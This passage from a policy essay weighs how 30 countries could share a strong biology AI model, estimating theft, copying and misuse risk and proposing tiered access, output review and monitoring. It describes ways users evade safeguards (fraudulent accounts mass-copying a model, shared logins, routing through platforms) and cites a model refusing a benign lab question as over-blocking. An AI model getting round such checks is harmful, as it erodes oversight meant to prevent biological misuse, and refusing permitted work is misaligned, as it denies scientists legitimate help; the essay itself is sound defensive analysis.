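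Brundage wants the project to be far enough ahead that it can pause when a safety test goes badly, without a careless rival overtaking it. But the same lead would make a theft more damaging. A model stolen today might have an open-weight equivalent within 4 to 7 months, while a model years ahead of its rivals would give the thief an advantage for years. The case for pooling therefore depends on reaching the highest level of security before the project pulls ahead, which is the order Brundage proposes. A government should be wary of a plan that promises to improve security after the first big training run.

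Brundage takes the danger of concentrated power seriously, but argues that people can build a technology in one place and control it from another. For example, a government can make an electricity company with a local monopoly serve everyone. Brundage suggests requiring approval for the most important decisions from a wider range of people, including some chosen at random who have no stake in any company or government.

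A shared gatekeeper could be an improvement for countries outside the laboratory. In June 2026 one government closed two models to the whole world with a letter. A board that needed a supermajority would find it much harder to cut off a single country over a quarrel. However, CFG gives votes only to full members, so most of the countries that depend on the service would have no say. The founders would lose little by giving partial members a few seats on the panel that hears disputes about access.

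A board's rules also do not bind the police or courts of the country where the data centre is. CERN's convention gives it legal privileges and immunities that help protect it from political pressure. An AI laboratory would need its host government to promise in a treaty not to seize the weights or order the service to close, with a narrow exception for emergencies. The United States, which Brundage wants to lead the project, would have to give up the power it used in June.

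## Choosing a mode for a shared scientific model: a worked case

Suppose 30 countries agree to share a model that is unusually good at biology and chemistry. It can design proteins, plan experiments and explain why an experiment failed. One member, the host state, runs the model in a data centre on its territory, and each country has 200 scientists who want to use it. Assume the best open-weight models are about a year behind in both subjects. The programme and its figures are invented, but any group of countries that shares a model will face similar choices.

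### The five questions for 30 countries

| Question | Results and products | Hosted access | Weights, one copy per country | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What capability leaves the host? | Perhaps 500 reviewed results a year | Answers to 6,000 scientists | The whole model, 30 times | None of the shared model, only the means to run open ones |
| Can recipients remove the safeguards? | No | No, but 6,000 people can try to get past them | Yes, at any of 30 institutes | Yes, on any open model |
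| Can the programme see the use? | It sees every commission | It sees every request | No | It sees project descriptions and chip-hours |
| Can it end access? | Yes, for future results | Yes, for one scientist, one laboratory or one country | No | Yes, if the chips stay in a shared data centre |
| Can recipients pass it on? | Yes, so reviewers must assume they will | They can pass on answers or lend a login | Yes, as a perfect copy | They can pass on what they make |

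If each of the 30 national copies has a 1% chance a year of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. With the toy case's figures, the expected number of successful misusers is about 23 a year if every thief publishes the file, and 2.3 if one in ten does.

Hosted access does better even with weak filters. Scientists need franker answers than the public, so assume that 90% of those who intend harm get the help they want:

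6,000 × 1/10,000 × 90% = 0.54

A trained scientist could do more damage than a typical member of the public, but that is equally true of scientists at 30 institutes with their own copies. The members should therefore rule out national copies, at least at first.

None of the other three modes is enough alone. Five hundred results a year would be one for every 12 scientists. Borrowed chips would leave everyone a year behind. Hosted access gives scientists the most, but it has a weakness that the 0.54 figure doesn't reflect.

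### Thirty million requests a year

If each scientist sends 20 requests on each of 250 working days, the programme receives:

6,000 × 20 × 250 = 30 million requests a year

That is nearly twice the 16 million exchanges in the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Those campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which made fewer than 700 exchanges each on average. An honest scientist in the programme, sending 5,000 requests a year, would look much busier than the average fraudulent account.

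One country's scientists would send a million requests a year, and DeepSeek's alleged total of 150,000 is 15% of that. To keep a country below DeepSeek's total, the programme would have to limit each scientist to three requests a day, and an AI agent can use that many on one step of an experiment. A quota large enough for science therefore cannot by itself prevent copying. It is still worth having, because it stops a thief with a stolen password from sending 100,000 requests overnight.

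Copying may add more risk than direct misuse. By the earlier estimate, a 1% chance that a recipient copies half of the model's uplift and publishes the result adds as much risk as 0.45 successful misusers. Suppose three of the 30 countries have the engineers to do this, and each has a 1% chance a year of doing it. The total is then equivalent to about 1.3 successful misusers, more than twice the figure for direct misuse. The programme should concentrate its checks for copying on those three countries.

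Patterns of use are more informative than totals. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello (2026) report that several experts they interviewed favoured even simple monitoring of the number and pattern of a user's queries. If copying made up 15% of a country's traffic, a random sample of 200 requests would contain about 30 examples. Each one might look harmless alone, but a reviewer could notice that a malaria laboratory was sending reworded versions of the same logic puzzle, especially by comparing the requests with the laboratory's declared project. A careful copier could write requests that resemble the laboratory's real work, but would then mostly collect answers about malaria.

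### A mixed design

The members can combine three modes, with two levels of hosted access:

| Part | Who gets it | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Results | All 30 countries, including hospitals and ministries without a vetted laboratory | Review before release |
| Hosted access for ordinary subjects | Vetted laboratories, with a named account for each scientist | Filters, usage records and comparison with the declared project |
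| Hosted access for hazardous subjects | Scientists with an approved project, say 300 of the 6,000 | Approval of each project, then inspection of files before they leave the system |
| Computing power for open models | Universities and public institutes in any member country | A description of the work, and closer inspection of large jobs |

Hazardous subjects would include dangerous viruses, toxins and changes that make a pathogen more harmful. Separating them allows the programme to relax its filters for most biology. If the other 5,700 scientists meet filters on hazardous subjects that stop 95% of those who intend harm, the expected number of successful misusers is:

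(5,700 × 5% + 300 × 90%) / 10,000 ≈ 0.06

That is about a tenth of the figure for giving all 6,000 scientists loose filters. The reduction depends on the approval process, because people who intend harm will try to join the 300. If all of them succeeded, the figure would return to 0.54.

A scientist who wants to work on a hazardous subject would submit a project plan, proof of funding and a signature from the institution's biosafety officer. Companies that make DNA to order often ask for such a signature before filling risky orders, according to Carter and Butchello. The scientist would then use the model inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system from which users cannot freely copy files. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes these environments for sensitive biological data. In some of them, staff already check outputs for private information,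 and the paper suggests that these staff also look for dangerous genetic sequences and laboratory instructions.

The review workload is manageable. If each of the 300 scientists wants to take out two files a week for 50 weeks, reviewers will see 30,000 files a year. At 20 minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or five to six full-time jobs. Inspection works well for a genetic sequence thousands of letters long, which nobody could memorise, but badly for short advice that a scientist can read on the screen and remember. The most dangerous kinds of advice therefore need a filter that acts before the answer appears, even for approved projects.

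The host should require the same accounts for access to any specialist tools connected to the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological foundation models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences, cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request. Without outside controls, such a tool would design whatever its user specified.

The borrowed chips are for work that members want to keep local, such as analysing patients' records or adapting a model to a regional language. Scientists can also use them while waiting for approval. The programme should spread the chips across several shared data centres, with at least one outside the host state.

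### How existing schemes compare

CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is planning a programme similar to this invented one. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine will serve researchers, public health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world, and CEPI will tier access by how easily someone could misuse each tool or data set.

Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels for biological AI tools. They would let anyone download a tool at the lowest level, such as one that predicts whether two proteins will interact. The highest level could include a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory data. Users would need a specific project to download that model, but could use it through a hosted service with only a verified identity, a link to the scientific community and a reason for access. The design above is stricter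 because it requires a project for hosted work on hazardous subjects. This requirement seems justified for a model that can help with many stages of a project, but would be excessive for a narrow tool.

Assigning the levels is harder than listing them. Carter and Butchello found that developers often judged risk case by case, with little guidance. NTI plans to define the tiers more clearly and to build a platform that demonstrates managed access. Until then, a programme would have to write its own list of hazardous subjects and expect to revise it.

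OpenAI relies more on vetting. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model trained not to refuse sophisticated questions, though it should still refuse clearly malicious ones. OpenAI checks each organisation's mission, intended use and security, then monitors use and can revoke access, but it does not block suspicious answers as the model writes them. The model scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for the general model it came from. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories, which apply as a group.

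OpenAI can turn down any applicant it doubts, but an international programme would be under pressure to accept laboratories from all 30 members, some with much weaker oversight than others. It would therefore have more reason than OpenAI to keep filters for the most dangerous requests.

Anthropic is more cautious. Its Fable models still block professional biology, but it is setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models. The first participants have enrolled. Anthropic has also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted Claude seats, for which the head of a laboratory passes a check and then adds the other members. Registering 6,000 scientists is therefore realistic, although registration for ordinary use is much simpler than approval for hazardous work.

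A US national laboratory that Carter and Butchello studied is a real example of sharing only results. It built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the American population. Federal agencies request scenarios, and the laboratory's staff run them and explain the findings in briefings. However, each run needs so much computing power that the laboratory can answer only a limited number of requests. The invented programme should expect a similar queue for its results.

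#### Identity and intent

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that content filters suit biology badly because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. It proposes a three-tier system of user checks inspired by banks' anti-money-laundering rules. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that such checks are weakened because scientists can share logins, countries differ in how well they supervise research, and intent is harder to verify than identity. It suggests keeping restrictions on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins even for verified researchers. The programme needs both filters and identity checks because they fail for different reasons.

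Vetting can also shut out the countries the programme is meant to help. Carter and Butchello note that common tests of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions, particularly over newer and poorer ones in the Global South. A new laboratory may have no publications and use a commercial email service. A person should make the decision and be able to accept other evidence, such as a video call and a reference from the national health ministry. The ministry should not have the final say, because it could vouch for a state weapons laboratory.

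Some scientists would not want to identify themselves to a platform run by a foreign government. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation because of what they study. Each national office could hold the names of its own scientists and give the host a permanent code for each user. The host could then follow one person's requests over months without knowing who they were, and ask for the name if it had specific grounds for suspicion.

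A code shared by a whole institute would not be enough. In the case Tom's Guide reported, some requests reached Claude through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. A provider that sees only the platform's account cannot tell one virologist's work from other users' work.

### When to loosen the rules and when to tighten them

The programme should relax its restrictions on a subject when tests show that the shared model adds little to what open models can already do. Trained scientists should take part in those tests, since most earlier studies used novices. Records of past file inspections can also inform the decision. If reviewers have inspected 3,000 files on a subject and found none dangerous, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such files is dangerous, provided that they can recognise a dangerous file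 and that future files will be similar. The programme can check whether reviewers would recognise a dangerous file by hiding harmless test files among the real ones, marked in a way that a competent reviewer should catch.

A clean record is much weaker evidence about a member country. On the toy case's assumption, a group of 200 scientists has only about a 2% chance of including anyone who intends harm, so nearly every country would have a clean first year even if it checked nobody. Testing how the country's national office works is more informative. The programme could submit a false application, or report a stolen account on a Friday evening and measure how long the office takes to close it. A country that does well could vet its own laboratories for ordinary subjects and get larger quotas. Good results would not justify giving the country the weights, because the programme could never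 take them back.

The programme should suspend an account at once for conduct such as hiding the user's location, sending requests through an unregistered platform, or asking for help unrelated to the approved project. Anthropic found the first two in the Tom's Guide case. OpenAI also watches for customers that leave security problems unresolved or change who uses the model without saying so. The programme should suspend a whole laboratory for either of these faults until the laboratory corrects it. If a national office refuses an inspection or protects a laboratory under investigation, the programme should return that country to receiving only results and computing power.

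Restricting access should be quicker than expanding it. A duty officer could suspend an account immediately, with a review within a few days, while freer access should require a vote and a trial with a few laboratories. Permissions should also lapse when the programme installs a stronger model, since 3,000 harmless files from the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

### If an equally strong open model appears

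If a company published an open-weight model as good as the shared one in every subject, an attacker would gain almost nothing from joining the programme, and honest scientists would be filling in forms to use a model no better than one anyone could download. The members should then drop project approvals, keep a simple hosted service for those who find it convenient, and move most of their money into chips and training. They would also no longer depend on the host state.

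They should test subject by subject whether open models match the shared one. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) tested several models with a question about removing human cells from patient samples before genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist gave two of the open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 85% for their best answers, and gave Claude Opus 5 75%. This is a good example of over-blocking, but one question marked by one expert cannot establish that the models are equal. If an open model matched the shared one in cell biology but not in virology, the programme should relax its rules only for cell biology.

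The open model would also make attacks by outsiders more likely, and stricter rules inside the programme could not prevent that. The members could respond by reserving more time on the shared model for work on vaccines, diagnostic tests and outbreak detection.

### If the programme expels a member

The host can close an expelled country's 200 accounts the same day without affecting the other 5,800 scientists, but the country would keep every answer it had received. After three years at full quota, it could have three million answers, close to the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot AI. A government that expects expulsion also has a strong incentive to collect as much as it can beforehand. As soon as expulsion proceedings begin, the programme should reduce the country's quota to what its active experiments need and examine its recent requests for signs of copying.

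The programme should still send an expelled country vaccine designs and outbreak warnings, because infections cross borders and most published results would reach it anyway. A scientist from that country who works in another member's laboratory should keep access through the employer. The programme would probably lose any chips on the expelled country's territory, which is another reason to keep chips in shared data centres.

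### If the host state cuts access

A cut-off by the host state would do the most damage to this design. All the other members would lose both hosted access and new results, because the same machines provide both. An order like the American one of June 2026 could also bar the programme's foreign staff from using the model they run. Only the chips in other countries would keep working, running open models that are a year behind.

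That may be an acceptable fallback for a programme that mainly does basic research. In a 19-day interruption like Fable 5's, the programme would lose about 13 of the year's 250 working days. A programme that countries rely on during epidemics needs a better fallback, and this is the only case where a second copy of the weights seems worth its risk.

The programme could store an encrypted copy in a well-protected data centre in another member country. Standard methods can split the key among five countries so that any three can unlock the file together. A thief who took only the encrypted file could not use it. Once the members unlocked the copy, it would carry the ordinary risk of theft. At 1% a year, that risk adds 0.9 expected successful misusers if the thief publishes the weights.

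The standby would not need many chips. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, a day's 120,000 requests come to 1.2 billion tokens. Over eight hours, that is about 42,000 tokens a second. Nine chips could produce that if each generates 5,000 tokens a second, as assumed earlier. A large model might need several dozen chips, which the members could take from the pool they already share.

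The host state would have to license the export of the copy before any dispute began, and it would give up its power to stop the programme on its own. It might agree if the three countries could unlock the copy only after an independent panel had confirmed that the cut-off was not a response to misuse or a serious jailbreak. If it still refused, the other members would know that their access depended on the host's goodwill, and should spend more of their budget on chips outside its territory.
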